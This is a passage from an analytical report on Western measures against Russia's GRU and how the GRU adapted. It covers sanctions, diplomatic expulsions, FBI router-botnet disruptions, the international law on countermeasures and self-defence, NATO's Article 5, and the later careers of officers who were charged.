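Sanctions also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. If a listed gang holds a hospital's files to ransom, paying may be an offence, and victims and their insurers have to check the British, EU and American lists separately.

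No government appears to have published the value of the assets it has frozen belonging to GRU officers or units. The information should exist, because banks in the EU must report frozen accounts to national authorities, which pass the details to the European Commission, and American banks must report blocked property to OFAC. But neither rule requires officials to publish a figure for each person. The large sums reported in the news are mostly the reserves of Russia's central bank, which Western governments immobilised under separate measures over the war in Ukraine. The amounts frozen from GRU officers are probably tiny, since few of them would keep savings in a country they spy on.

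## Expulsions, disruption of hacking infrastructure, and countermeasures

Some GRU officers live in the West under diplomatic cover in Russian embassies and consulates, and a host government can expel them within days. Governments can also cut hackers in Moscow off from the equipment they work through, which includes many home routers belonging to other people. Harsher options are military hacking, countermeasures (acts that would be illegal if Russia had not broken the law first), and armed force.

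### Expulsions and closed consulates

Foreign ministries usually order expulsions, though presidents and prime ministers tend to decide the large ones. A consulate needs the host country's consent to operate, so the host can also close it.

Britain expelled 23 Russians on 14 March 2018, ten days after the Salisbury poisoning, and called them undeclared intelligence officers. Within weeks more than 20 other countries had also expelled Russians, bringing the total above 150. The United States expelled 60 and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. At that point Britain had publicly blamed the Russian state but not the GRU, whose officers it charged only in September. Russia expelled similar numbers in return, closed the American and British consulates in St Petersburg, and shut down the British Council's operations in Russia.

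The largest wave of expulsions came in 2022, in response to the invasion of Ukraine rather than to sabotage. That November, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service (MI5), said that European governments had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, and that MI5 judged over 400 of them to be spies. He did not say how many belonged to the GRU.

When a country expels a GRU officer from an embassy, the GRU loses someone who can meet recruits, hand over cash and help colleagues who fly in for an operation. Allies share the names of the people they expel, so a known officer will struggle to get another Western posting. But expelling embassy staff does little to stop visiting teams like the one the Dutch caught in 2018. In October 2024 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, linked the expulsions to Russia's growing use of criminals and other proxies. The expulsions may have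 changed who carries out the sabotage more than they reduced the amount of it.

Several governments have used these measures specifically against sabotage. In May 2024, after prosecutors brought charges over the Leyton warehouse fire, Britain expelled the Russian defence attaché, whom it described as an undeclared GRU officer. Poland closed three Russian consulates: Poznań in October 2024 over sabotage attempts, Kraków in May 2025 over a fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre, and Gdańsk in November 2025 after an explosion on a railway line. Russia closed a Polish consulate each time. Poland now has no Russian consulates left to close, so any further step of this kind would have to affect the embassy.

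Most of the expulsions of 2026 were for spying. In July, Italy expelled two military attachés, who normally come from the GRU (The Moscow Times' *Italy Expels 2 Russian Embassy Employees for Spying* (2026)). In September, Hungary expelled ten diplomats, whose conduct it called incompatible with their status (The Moscow Times' *Hungary Expels 10 Russian Diplomats for ‘Unacceptable Activities’* (2026)). Cyprus expelled two in November, and The Insider (2026) identified one of them, Alexander Shevtsov, as a GRU officer.

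Austria has expelled 18 Russian diplomats since 2020, including four in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026). It has few other options because diplomats have immunity from prosecution and Austrian law punishes foreign espionage only if it targets Austria's own interests. In May the government expelled three embassy employees over antennas that allegedly intercepted the satellite internet traffic of international organisations in Vienna, a form of spying that may not be a crime under Austrian law.

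The main risk is retaliation. Germany also responded to the Leipzig drone incident by closing the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, as Moulson reported. The Russian Embassy said that more than 150 staff and relatives would have to leave Germany, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany, Russia order consulate closures in sabotage dispute*. Six days after Berlin's announcement, Moscow closed the German consulate in St Petersburg and the Goethe-Institut's branches in three cities, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders Closures of German Consulate and Cultural Centers in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026). The Russian closures ended most of Germany's contact with ordinary Russians outside its embassy.

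Xinhua's *Russia closes Romania's Consulate General in St. Petersburg* (2026) reported that Romania and Russia had closed consulates belonging to each other that June over a drone that hit a block of flats in Galați. Nobody described that crash as GRU sabotage. Since governments also close consulates over other incidents, Moscow can't easily tell from a closure which conduct it has to stop.

Since January 2026 the EU has required Russian diplomats to give notice before travelling to another member state. This is milder than expulsion, but it makes it harder for an officer posted to Vienna to run agents in Prague.

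### Taking hijacked routers away from the GRU

GRU hackers often route their traffic through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that they control remotely. An attack on a ministry then appears to come from a family's router in another country. The FBI has disrupted four of these networks:

| Operation | GRU unit | Devices in the network | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPNFilter, May 2018 | 74455 | At least 500,000 routers and storage devices | Seized a web domain that the malware contacted |
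| Cyclops Blink, March 2022 | 74455 | Thousands of firewalls and routers | Removed malware from the devices that controlled the rest |
| Moobot, January 2024 | 26165 | Hundreds of routers, or over 1,000 by another FBI count | Deleted files and blocked remote access |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | 26165 | Thousands of routers worldwide | Reset routers in the United States |

The FBI needs a warrant to search and alter hacked equipment because the equipment belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. Until December 2016, a federal judge could usually authorise searches only within the court's own district. A change to the rules of criminal procedure now lets one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. Prosecutors must show probable cause, as for any search warrant, and the FBI must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, though it can do so afterwards.

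The 2018 operation against VPNFilter was the simplest. The malware had infected devices in at least 54 countries, according to Cisco figures reported by SecurityWeek. Restarting a router cleared the stage of the malware that could do damage, but an earlier stage survived and contacted a domain to download a replacement. The FBI seized that domain so that it could redirect the traffic to its own server and collect the addresses of infected devices, which a non-profit group then passed to internet providers and national response teams. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* warned that the devices would stay vulnerable to reinfection. It also treated APT28 and Sandworm as one group, but the department later attributed the network to Sandworm alone.

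Unit 74455 had a replacement working by June 2019, about 13 months later. Investigators did not expose this second network, Cyclops Blink, until February 2022. The manufacturer WatchGuard issued a removal tool the same day, but by mid-March most of the infected devices still had the malware. After a court approved the operation on 18 March, the FBI removed the malware from every control device it had identified and closed the ports the hackers had used to reach them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*, the operation did not touch the thousands of devices further down the network, which their owners still had to clean.

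The operation of January 2024 is the best documented, and the hackers recovered from it fastest. Criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had their factory passwords, and Unit 26165 had then added its own scripts. The court order let the FBI send commands through Moobot. Agents copied and deleted the stolen and malicious files, then changed the firewall rules so that nobody could manage the routers from the internet. For a limited time they could also record where traffic came from and went, but not its content, to detect GRU attempts to get back in. Owners could undo these changes by resetting the router, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned that resetting it without changing the password would leave it open to hackers again.

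The FBI took down the botnet's control server on 26 January. By early February, the criminal who ran the botnet had moved some of the devices to a new server, according to *Router Roulette*, a paper by the security firm Trend Micro. More than 350 rented servers in data centres also remained compromised. On 6 February, hackers used one of Unit 26165's remaining devices to try to steal passwords from government officials in several countries. The GRU hardly had to rebuild anything, because it had been using a criminal's network and the FBI had reached only part of it. Trend Micro still thought the operation had significantly disrupted the unit's infrastructure, and attributed what the FBI had missed to legal and technical limits.

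In the latest case, the GRU had changed the settings on TP-Link routers to send requests for website addresses to GRU servers. For selected victims, those servers returned false addresses for services such as Microsoft's webmail, allowing the hackers to intercept passwords and login tokens. The FBI wrote commands that restored the proper settings on routers in more than 23 states and blocked the hackers' original means of access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. The warrant covered only American routers. The telecoms company Lumen had seen over 18,000 internet addresses in at least 120 countries communicating with the GRU's servers at the network's peak in December 2025. Lumen helped take those servers offline but expects the unit to resume by other means.

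Companies can also go to court themselves. In April 2022 Microsoft used an American civil court order to take over seven domains that APT28 was using against Ukrainian and Western targets. It had already done this 15 times, seizing more than 100 domains.

These operations deprive the GRU of access and time, and sometimes expose a method. The main danger is to the routers' owners, since a faulty command could cut off a household or a doctor's surgery. The Justice Department says it tested its commands extensively in 2024 and 2026 and that the routers kept working normally. Hackers also learn from a takedown that someone has been watching them. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a study of Russia's cyber proxies for the British think tank Chatham House, found a wider weakness: governments often leave alone the hosting firms,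 payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges that let a disrupted group start again.

### Military cyber operations

Governments say much less about hacking by their armed forces. In the United States the president can authorise it and has delegated some of that power to the defence secretary. In Britain ministers approve the work of the National Cyber Force, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies run together. In June 2022 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine, but he did not describe any. The British force said in 2023 that it carries out operations daily and often tries to make opponents lose confidence in their own information and systems, but it did not list its targets.

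Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much this has harmed the GRU. The risks are easier to see. An operation can use up access that took years to gain, damage the wrong system or provoke retaliation. Political support for such operations can also change. In early 2025 American media reported that the defence secretary had ordered a pause in offensive cyber operations against Russia, but the Pentagon denied this.

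### Three thresholds in international law

When the FBI cleans a router in Ohio, it is acting on American territory under American law and needs no justification from international law. A government that wants to act against Russia itself has three legal categories available:

| Category | What must have happened first | Main limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing | The act must itself be lawful | Expelling a diplomat |
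| Countermeasure | Russia has breached an obligation it owes to the responding state | Proportionate, temporary, without force | Disabling a GRU server in Russia |
| Self-defence | An armed attack, under way or imminent | Necessary and proportionate; reported to the UN Security Council | A military strike |

Retorsion needs no proof, which largely explains why governments prefer it. Travel bans fall into this category too.

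The rules on countermeasures come mostly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom, although they aren't a treaty. The responding state must show that Russia was responsible for the act and that the act broke international law. Responsibility is fairly simple to show for the GRU, because a state answers for its own armed forces even when they exceed their orders. For a group like CARR, the responding state generally has to show that Russia instructed, directed or controlled the operation. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that this high threshold often lets Russia escape responsibility for what its proxies do.

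Governments disagree about which rule of international law a hack breaks. France holds that a cyberattack can violate a state's sovereignty merely by penetrating its systems or producing effects on its territory. Britain recognises no separate sovereignty rule in cyberspace, and asks whether the attack was a use of force or coerced a state in matters it has the right to decide itself. Wiping the computers of a Pennsylvania hospital would break international law under the French view, but not clearly under the British one.

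A countermeasure may lawfully be used only to make Russia stop or make amends, not to punish it. Before acting, the responding state should normally call on Russia to comply and announce what it intends to do, though it can skip the announcement if it must act urgently to protect its rights. It must also direct the measure at Russia, which is difficult when the GRU works through hijacked routers in Germany or Brazil, because disabling them could violate the rights of a country that had done nothing wrong. No government appears to have publicly described any response to a GRU hack as a countermeasure.

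The threshold for self-defence is much higher. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. Most governments that have published a view would judge a cyberattack by whether its effects resemble those of a conventional attack, such as deaths or widespread destruction. France would also consider severe economic damage. The United States rejects the court's distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

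Governments are cautious about using that right even after physical violence, as Britain's response to the Salisbury poisoning shows. Prime Minister Theresa May called the poisoning an unlawful use of force against the United Kingdom, but her government responded with expulsions. If one of the 2024 parcels had brought down a cargo plane with its crew, the case for calling it an armed attack would have been much stronger.

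### Acting for an injured ally

Any government may expel Russian diplomats over an attack on another state, as dozens did in 2018 after the Salisbury poisoning. Whether it may also take countermeasures on that state's behalf is disputed. The traditional view is that only the injured state may take them. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States supports this view, since the court said that wrongs short of an armed attack could justify countermeasures by their victims but not by the United States. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility left the question open.

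In 2019, Estonia's president challenged the traditional view that only an injured state may take countermeasures, saying that other states may take them to support the victim. A small country that has been badly hurt may be unable to hack the GRU, so a right it must exercise alone is of little use to it. France rejected Estonia's position the same year. Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to conclude that the law allows countermeasures by uninjured states, though it accepted that one state may help another on request.

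Opponents worry that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers based on secret evidence. The Polish grid attack partly supports that worry, since an ally acting on the first attribution might have struck the wrong Russian agency. But the traditional view also has the odd result that allies could bomb a base in response to a grave attack, because the UN Charter allows them to use force together after an armed attack, but might not be allowed to disable a server in response to a smaller one.

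### Whether Russia must stop hackers on its soil

States have long accepted a general duty, which lawyers call due diligence, not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included a Russian wrote a voluntary version for hacking, which the General Assembly endorsed.

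France, Germany and the Netherlands consider the duty binding in cyberspace, while Britain and the United States say there is not yet enough state practice to establish it. The disagreement matters mainly for attacks by criminals and activists, since Russia is already responsible for what GRU officers do. If the duty binds Russia, a victim could tell Moscow about a gang in St Petersburg, wait for it to do nothing, and treat that failure as a breach without proving who gave the gang its orders.

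The same duty of due diligence would bind Western governments. The GRU leased American servers for its attack on the Democrats and hijacked routers in more than 23 states. The duty requires only reasonable efforts by a government that knows about the problem. The FBI's clean-ups would probably meet that standard, but a government with fewer resources might be accused of failing to act.

### Why NATO has not used Article 5

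Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally then takes the action it considers necessary, which need not be military. NATO said in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and that members would decide case by case. In 2021 it added that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. It has never said how much damage that would take.

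NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The GRU's most destructive hacking has mainly hit Ukraine, which is not a member. NotPetya did great damage in member states, destroying data and costing companies money, but it is not publicly known to have killed anyone. Britain took eight months to blame the Russian military for it, and by then a collective emergency response would have made little sense. No victim asked for such a response, which would have required all the allies to agree.

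On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as Hakmeh and colleagues recount. Western governments blamed Russia, but NATO did not treat the cyberattack as an armed attack.

NATO has not gone that far over physical sabotage either. After Germany blamed Russia for the Leipzig drone, Secretary General Mark Rutte called the evidence clear and promised full solidarity, according to Anadolu's *NATO expresses solidarity with Germany after alleged Russian ‘hybrid attack’ in Leipzig*. The American envoy to NATO considered the incident more worrying than other recent ones (The Jerusalem Post's *NATO will not tolerate hybrid actions against members, US envoy says*). According to the German report *Misslungener Anschlagsversuch*, the allies discussed it, but not under Article 4, which provides for consultations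 when a member feels threatened. Poland and Estonia had invoked Article 4 a year earlier over Russian drones and fighter jets in their airspace.

Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) reports the objection that such restraint undermines the alliance's deterrence. But invoking Article 5 over a bomb that did not go off would also have been risky. If the 32 governments had failed to agree, or had agreed only on more expulsions, Moscow would have learned how little the guarantee meant for attacks of this kind.

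## What the GRU did after it was named, charged and sanctioned

The GRU kept operating after every major Western measure since 2018, and each time some of its targets were outside Ukraine. At least two of the officers whose exposure embarrassed it went on to more senior or more influential work. Its methods changed most in 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments took some of their strongest measures that same year, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

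### Measures and the operations that followed

The table groups measures taken close together in time and lists each operation beside the most recent group of measures before it. Besides the cases already described, it draws on MITRE's *Sandworm Team*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups; the National Security Archive's chronology of the cyberwar in Ukraine (2023); and *APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024), a report on Unit 74455 by the security firm Mandiant.

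| Measures | GRU operations known from the next 12 months | Destructive or disruptive | Outside Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018: US lists the GRU; mass expulsions over Salisbury | The Hague team; emails to a British defence laboratory (both April 2018) | Neither | Both |
| July to December 2018: US charges 12 officers, then seven; Dutch disclosure; US lists 15 more officers | Break-ins to mail servers worldwide (2019); anti-doping bodies (September 2019); Georgian websites and broadcasters (October 2019) | Georgia | All |
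| February to October 2020: allies blame Unit 74455 for Georgia; first EU listings; US charges over NotPetya | Norwegian parliament's email (August 2020); Estonian ministries (late 2020) | Neither | Both |
| April 2021: Czechia blames Unit 29155 for Vrbětice and expels diplomats; US lists technology suppliers | WhisperGate (January 2022); a break-in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi (February 2022); wipers at the start of the invasion | WhisperGate and the other wipers | The Wi-Fi break-in |
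| March to May 2022: mass expulsions; FBI cleans up Cyclops Blink; allies blame the GRU for WhisperGate | Failed attempt at a blackout (April 2022); more wipers; a power cut (October 2022); Prestige ransomware in Poland and Ukraine (October 2022) | All, though the April attempt failed | Prestige |
| August 2023: allies expose GRU malware for Android phones | Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator (December 2023); American and Polish water utilities, claimed by CARR (January 2024) | Kyivstar; at least one American utility | The water utilities |
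| January to September 2024: FBI disrupts Moobot; US lists two CARR hackers; WhisperGate charges | IKEA fire in Vilnius (May 2024); incendiary parcels (July 2024); Danish water utility (December 2024, link to the GRU indirect) | All | All |
| December 2024 to July 2025: EU lists Unit 29155 and its hackers; France accuses the GRU; Britain lists three units | A Ukrainian grain company (September 2025); hijacked routers in 120 countries (peak in December 2025) | The grain company | The routers |
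| December 2025 to July 2026: US charges over CARR; FBI resets routers; joint EU and British package | The 12 months are not yet over | | |

The table leaves out the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system because Britain and the EU's member states blamed the FSB for it.

Early signs from the last period are not encouraging. In November 2026, British officials warned companies supplying Ukraine that Russia had stepped up sabotage attempts against European defence facilities in recent months, often using recruits (Moroziuk, 2026, *UK warns companies supplying Ukraine of Russian sabotage threat*). Three days later, *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* (Rannou, 2026) covered a report in which Germany and Poland were judged "highly likely" to remain the main targets. Both articles are about Russian sabotage in general, so they provide little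 evidence of the GRU's share.

The longest lull in destructive hacking lasted from October 2019 to January 2022, after the charges and listings of 2018 and through those of 2020. Roncone and colleagues describe Unit 74455's work in Ukraine from 2019 to January 2022 as espionage and "pre-positioning", which means getting into networks in order to use them later. The unit may have been preparing for a war rather than showing restraint. According to the British government, it had also been preparing to disrupt the Tokyo Olympics before the organisers postponed them. Planning documents from 2020 could settle the question if they recorded that somebody had called off an attack, and why.

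Some operations take years to come to light, so the rows that show little activity may gain entries later. Unit 29155 hacked Qatar's largest bank in 2016 and posed as Turkish nationalists when it leaked the data. Nobody publicly linked the hack to the GRU until 2025, when The Insider published *Hidden Bear*, an investigation based on leaked emails, phone records and a server the unit had left unprotected.

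### What became of the officers

Anatoliy Kovalev is the only officer whom American prosecutors charged in both July 2018 and October 2020. The second indictment doesn't prove that the first failed to stop him, because the emails that prosecutors attribute to him personally all went out before July 2018. Prosecutors say that the wider conspiracy lasted until October 2019, but they say very little about what Kovalev did in its final year.

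The career of Evgenii Serebriakov (also spelled Yevgeny Serebryakov) is better evidence. He was the hacker whose laptop the Dutch seized in The Hague. In March 2023 *Wired* reported, citing unnamed Western intelligence officials, that he had taken charge of Sandworm the previous spring. Illia Vitiuk, a senior official of Ukraine's security service, also named him as Sandworm's head. Ukrinform reported that the service had charged Serebriakov over the attack on Kyivstar. That attack cut off phone service for about 24 million customers.

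The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2025) also states that Serebriakov has led Sandworm "since spring 2022". This may not be independent confirmation, because the date matches the one in *Wired* and the Council often compiles its files from published material. The Ukrainian account is stronger evidence because Vitiuk's own service investigated the Kyivstar attack. All three accounts agree, and no one seems to have published a conflicting one.

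The GRU apparently gave its main sabotage unit to a man who had been caught abroad with his equipment, charged by the United States, and sanctioned in both North America and Europe. His exposure may even have helped him, since he could no longer travel safely but could still run a unit from Moscow.

Viktor Netyksho, who commanded Unit 26165 when American prosecutors charged him in 2018, is now involved in training its recruits. *Welcome to the GRU University, Where Moscow Turns Students into Spies* (Minisini, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he signed a letter in February 2024 about exams in a secret department of Bauman University in Moscow. The Insider's *The GRU's Hogwarts* describes another letter, in which the department's deputy head sent Netyksho its reports on staffing and training. Both articles, which are based on the same leak of more than 2,000 documents, call him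 a general.

Minisini and colleagues found that the department assigns 10 to 15 students a year to GRU units before they graduate. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts the department at about 250 students, but the department also trains people for other parts of the General Staff. Graduates of 2024 went straight into Units 26165 and 74455. Vladislav Borovkov, one of the officers charged over WhisperGate, also studied at the university. The charges evidently didn't cut off the supply of recruits, although the documents don't show how many good candidates chose civilian jobs instead. One examiner complained of a student's "insufficient understanding of how to conduct remote network attacks".

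Being named has made some officers easier targets for private revenge. In 2023 Ukrainian activists broke into the email of Sergei Morgachev, a lieutenant colonel charged in July 2018, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian hackers get access to Russian top-ranking intel officer's email*. They copied his personal documents and ordered him FBI souvenirs, according to The Debrief's *Hacktivists Order FBI Memorabilia and Sex Toys For Fugitive Russian Intel Officer*.

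Amin Stigal, the civilian charged in the WhisperGate case, may be the wrong man. The Insider found no digital trace linking him to Unit 29155's hackers, but it found many traces of his father, Tim, who had founded the hacking team and whom American prosecutors had charged separately with bank-card fraud. Amin has called the charges nonsense, and his father says the Americans misidentified him. The Insider says Amin may have helped his father unknowingly. A trial would have tested these claims, but none is likely while Amin stays in Russia.

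### Praise, reprimands and travel

In November 2018, a month after the Dutch press conference, President Putin praised GRU officers' professionalism at the agency's centenary celebrations and suggested restoring its old name, which it had officially lost in 2010. Igor Kostyukov took over the agency that month despite being under American sanctions, and the EU text of May 2025 still describes him as its head. Medals for particular hacks are harder to trace, since Russia keeps many military awards secret.

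There is very little evidence that officers lost their jobs because of Western measures. In the autumn of 2018, Russian media cited anonymous sources as saying that the GRU's leaders had been reprimanded for their failures. Kostyukov's predecessor, Igor Korobov, died that November after what the defence ministry called a long illness. Tim Stigal left Unit 29155's hacking team shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, but he had been seriously ill, and no Western government had yet linked him to the GRU.

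In 2019 Unit 29155 helped to publish leaked documents about Serbian arms sales, which embarrassed a government friendly to Moscow. According to emails seen by The Insider, Putin himself intervened, and the unit's leaders were disciplined and told not to run uncoordinated operations again. This is the best-documented reprimand, and it was unrelated to Western charges. The GRU can evidently be punished for an operation when the president dislikes the result. Meanwhile the unit used another campaign, false stories about American biological laboratories, to justify tens of millions of dollars in extra state funding.

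The charges and listings have probably kept known officers at home. The EU lists all four men caught in The Hague as located in Moscow, with passports that expired in April 2022. Yuriy Denisov, the colonel charged over WhisperGate, used to travel to Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands under a false name that journalists have since published. There seem to be no reliable reports of any of these men being in the West after their exposure.

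But the GRU can send people nobody has named yet. One student in the Bauman files, born Ivan Makarov, legally became "Mark Fisher" in March 2024, with a new passport and social security number. He is due to graduate in 2027. Minisini and colleagues think the GRU may plan to send him to the West under that identity.

### Reaching Wi-Fi without sending a team

Unit 26165 had sent teams abroad when it couldn't break in from Russia, but in early 2022 it found a way to attack a target's Wi-Fi without sending anyone. The target was an organisation with staff who worked on Ukraine. The security firm Volexity discovered the break-in shortly before the invasion and published its account in November 2024, after Microsoft had described one of the tools used and tied it to APT28.

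The hackers first guessed passwords for the organisation's online services. Some of the guesses worked, but the services also required a second proof of identity, so the hackers couldn't log in over the internet. The organisation's Wi-Fi network required only a username and password. To get within range, they hacked an organisation across the street, as SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes. There they found a computer with a Wi-Fi adapter and used it to join the target's network.

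They had reached some of these neighbours through other neighbours, in a chain of up to three networks, according to TechSpot. After the victim shut them out, they got back in through one machine connected to both the Wi-Fi and the office's wired network. They used an account whose password nobody had reset, TechTarget reported.

TechSpot calls the technique an evolution of the close-access operations exposed in The Hague. Exposure is a plausible reason for the change, because the Dutch had published the team's faces and photographs of its equipment, and parking at a hotel near a sensitive building had become riskier. But there are other good explanations. Better security on the victim's online services had made its Wi-Fi the weakest way in, and pandemic travel rules had made trips harder in 2020 and 2021. A remote attack also costs less than sending a four-man team with a car and antennas,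 so the unit might have adopted the method anyway.

Knowing when and where the GRU's teams operated would help to decide between these explanations. If investigators found that the GRU had used neighbours' computers before April 2018, exposure could not have prompted the idea. If they found that its teams had stopped going to the West but still travelled to countries unlikely to arrest them, fear of arrest would look more important than cost.

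### Cheaper tools and borrowed access

Unit 74455 used to build elaborate malware, such as the program that caused the 2016 Kyiv blackout. Since 2022 it has relied increasingly on disposable tools. Roncone and colleagues saw it move from its own simple wipers to ordinary programs such as WinRAR, which compresses files, and SDelete, a Microsoft utility that erases them. In October 2022 it cut power by misusing a component of the grid operator's own control software. It also bought more tools and server space from criminals, which made its attacks harder to link to earlier ones.

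The timing of this change fits the war better than it fits public attribution, though attribution does give hackers a reason to make it, because a distinctive program can identify them. The change came after years of indictments and public reports, when the unit suddenly had to attack Ukrainian networks month after month and antivirus firms were blocking each new wiper within days. Roncone and colleagues found that the attacks came in waves, with gaps in which the unit probably restocked. If exposure mattered more, the unit should also have changed tools after major disclosures when it was carrying out few attacks. It did so at least once, when it replaced VPNFilter with Cyclops Blink, but the FBI had already seized the domain that the older network needed.

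More recently, Sandworm has used access that others obtained. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports ESET's finding that the group UAC-0099 broke into a Ukrainian grain company in July 2025 and Sandworm wiped the company's data two months later. The intruders controlled one of their programs through Yggdrasil, a decentralised network, instead of an ordinary server, which would leave the FBI with no single server to seize.

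This may be less of a change than it seems, because although ESET treats UAC-0099 as a separate group, Roncone and colleagues described it in 2024 as part of Sandworm. If they are right, one team in the unit passed the job to another. Messages between the two groups, or evidence of who paid them, would show whether the GRU had begun to depend on outsiders.

Unit 26165 has mostly continued to spy. According to a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, since 2022 it has targeted Western logistics and technology companies, including those that deliver aid to Ukraine. The war is the obvious reason for these targets.

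### Activist fronts and supplier companies

The GRU was already inventing activists, such as Guccifer 2.0 and CyberCaliphate, before 2018. After the invasion it put more effort into Telegram channels with large pro-Russian followings. Roncone and colleagues link three of them to Sandworm: XakNet Team, CARR and Solntsepek. They found the closest ties with CARR, whose channel published data stolen through Sandworm's servers and once announced an attack before it happened.

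In January 2024, CARR also posted videos of someone changing the settings of water systems in the United States and Poland. A local official in the United States later confirmed that a tank had overflowed. Roncone and colleagues could not verify that Sandworm was involved. Sandworm's malware had already been found in American power and water networks in 2014, according to the National Security Archive's chronology.

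Yuliya Pankratova, one of the two CARR hackers on the American sanctions list, also founded Z-Pentest, according to the Council of the EU. So at least one sanctioned hacker carried on under a new name. American agencies say the new group formed because CARR's administrators were unhappy with the money and support they were getting from the GRU. By that account, Z-Pentest worked separately from the GRU, so its attack on the Danish water utility would be poor evidence of what the GRU itself was doing.

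Volunteer hackers have since caused burst pipes, spoiled food and fires, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories, utilities* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) says the investigation covered targets in 20 NATO countries.

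Publicity seems to be at least as important a reason for the GRU to work through activists as fear of charges and sanctions. The activists' channels exaggerate the damage and make the war look popular. The war also produced plenty of willing volunteers. Fear of charges and sanctions may play a part, because using activists makes the Russian state's responsibility harder to prove, but the GRU has been surprisingly careless about hiding the connection. If concealment were its main aim, it would probably use activists most often for attacks that could bring serious retaliation, and it would stay off their channels.

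The GRU has used supplier companies for even longer. Evgeniy Bashev's company Impuls, which supported Unit 29155's hackers, was registered in 2010. Leaked documents from another Russian firm, NTC Vulkan, describe a hacking system commissioned by Unit 74455. The US Treasury sanctioned several technology companies in 2021 for helping Russian intelligence, but in 2024 Roncone and colleagues still believed that Sandworm relied on a range of Russian firms.

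According to The Insider, Roman Puntus of Unit 29155 set up a second company, Aegaeon-Impulse, modelled on Bashev's, apparently to make the unit's role easier to deny. But he registered it in the name of a woman with whom he had a child, and it received GRU money and made drones. Private gain may explain the arrangement as well as secrecy does. The company's accounts could help clarify his motive by showing how much of the money was spent on hacking.

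Around 2019, Unit 29155 began replacing criminal and freelance hackers with its own staff, because freelancers had become expensive and it couldn't always promise criminals immunity. Puntus and Tim Stigal looked for students to hire at a hacking contest in Voronezh. Their first recruit earned 400,000 roubles a month, about $5,100. The GRU's decision to put more hackers on its own payroll suggests that keeping its officers' names out of indictments was not its main concern.

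### Hired amateurs

The head of MI5 has linked the expulsions of 2022 to Russia's growing use of hired proxies, but Unit 29155 had already used such proxies in Ukraine. The Insider found that in the summer of 2021 the unit paid people it had recruited online between $1 and $5 each to paint insults about President Zelensky on walls. They had to send photographs with the location and report how many steps they had walked. That October a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at the home of Ihor Zhovkva, a senior adviser to Zelensky, after someone promised him $7,000 through a messaging app. The unit's files included Zhovkva's address, photographs of his house and a budget for the job.

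So the expulsions cannot have given the GRU the idea of hiring strangers, though they may have made the practice more useful in the West. The war gave Russia more reasons to attack European suppliers, while messaging apps and cryptocurrency made strangers cheap to hire. The mass expulsions of 2018 were not followed by a comparable rise in arson by hired strangers, which suggests that losing embassy staff is not enough by itself to cause one.

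Comparing countries could help show whether expulsions led the GRU to rely more on amateurs. If they did, the share of attacks by amateurs should have risen most where Russian embassies lost the most intelligence officers, after allowing for how much aid each country sends to Ukraine. This would require reliable figures for both amateur attacks and expelled officers, and governments rarely say which expelled diplomats belonged to the GRU.

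### No second NotPetya

No later GRU attack has spread from company to company around the world as NotPetya did in June 2017. The attack on satellite modems in February 2022 hit customers of one network, and its malware did not copy itself from victim to victim. The unit could still spread malware, and at the start of the invasion it used a program that installed a wiper on other computers it found on the same local network.

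The GRU may also have passed up a chance for a larger attack. Roncone and colleagues describe how Sandworm broke into a software developer and through it reached critical infrastructure in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. M.E.Doc's update server had given it much the same position in 2017, but this time it wiped the computers of only one chosen organisation.

There are several possible reasons for the change:

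- The charges, sanctions and public blame may have persuaded Russia that uncontrolled damage in the West was too costly.
- Since 2022 the Kremlin has had a much stronger reason to avoid an attack that might bring NATO into the war.
- NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. Roncone and colleagues think Russia worries that others will copy Sandworm's methods.
- A worm is hard to time and aim, so it is poorly suited to supporting a missile strike, and it can destroy access that spies still want.
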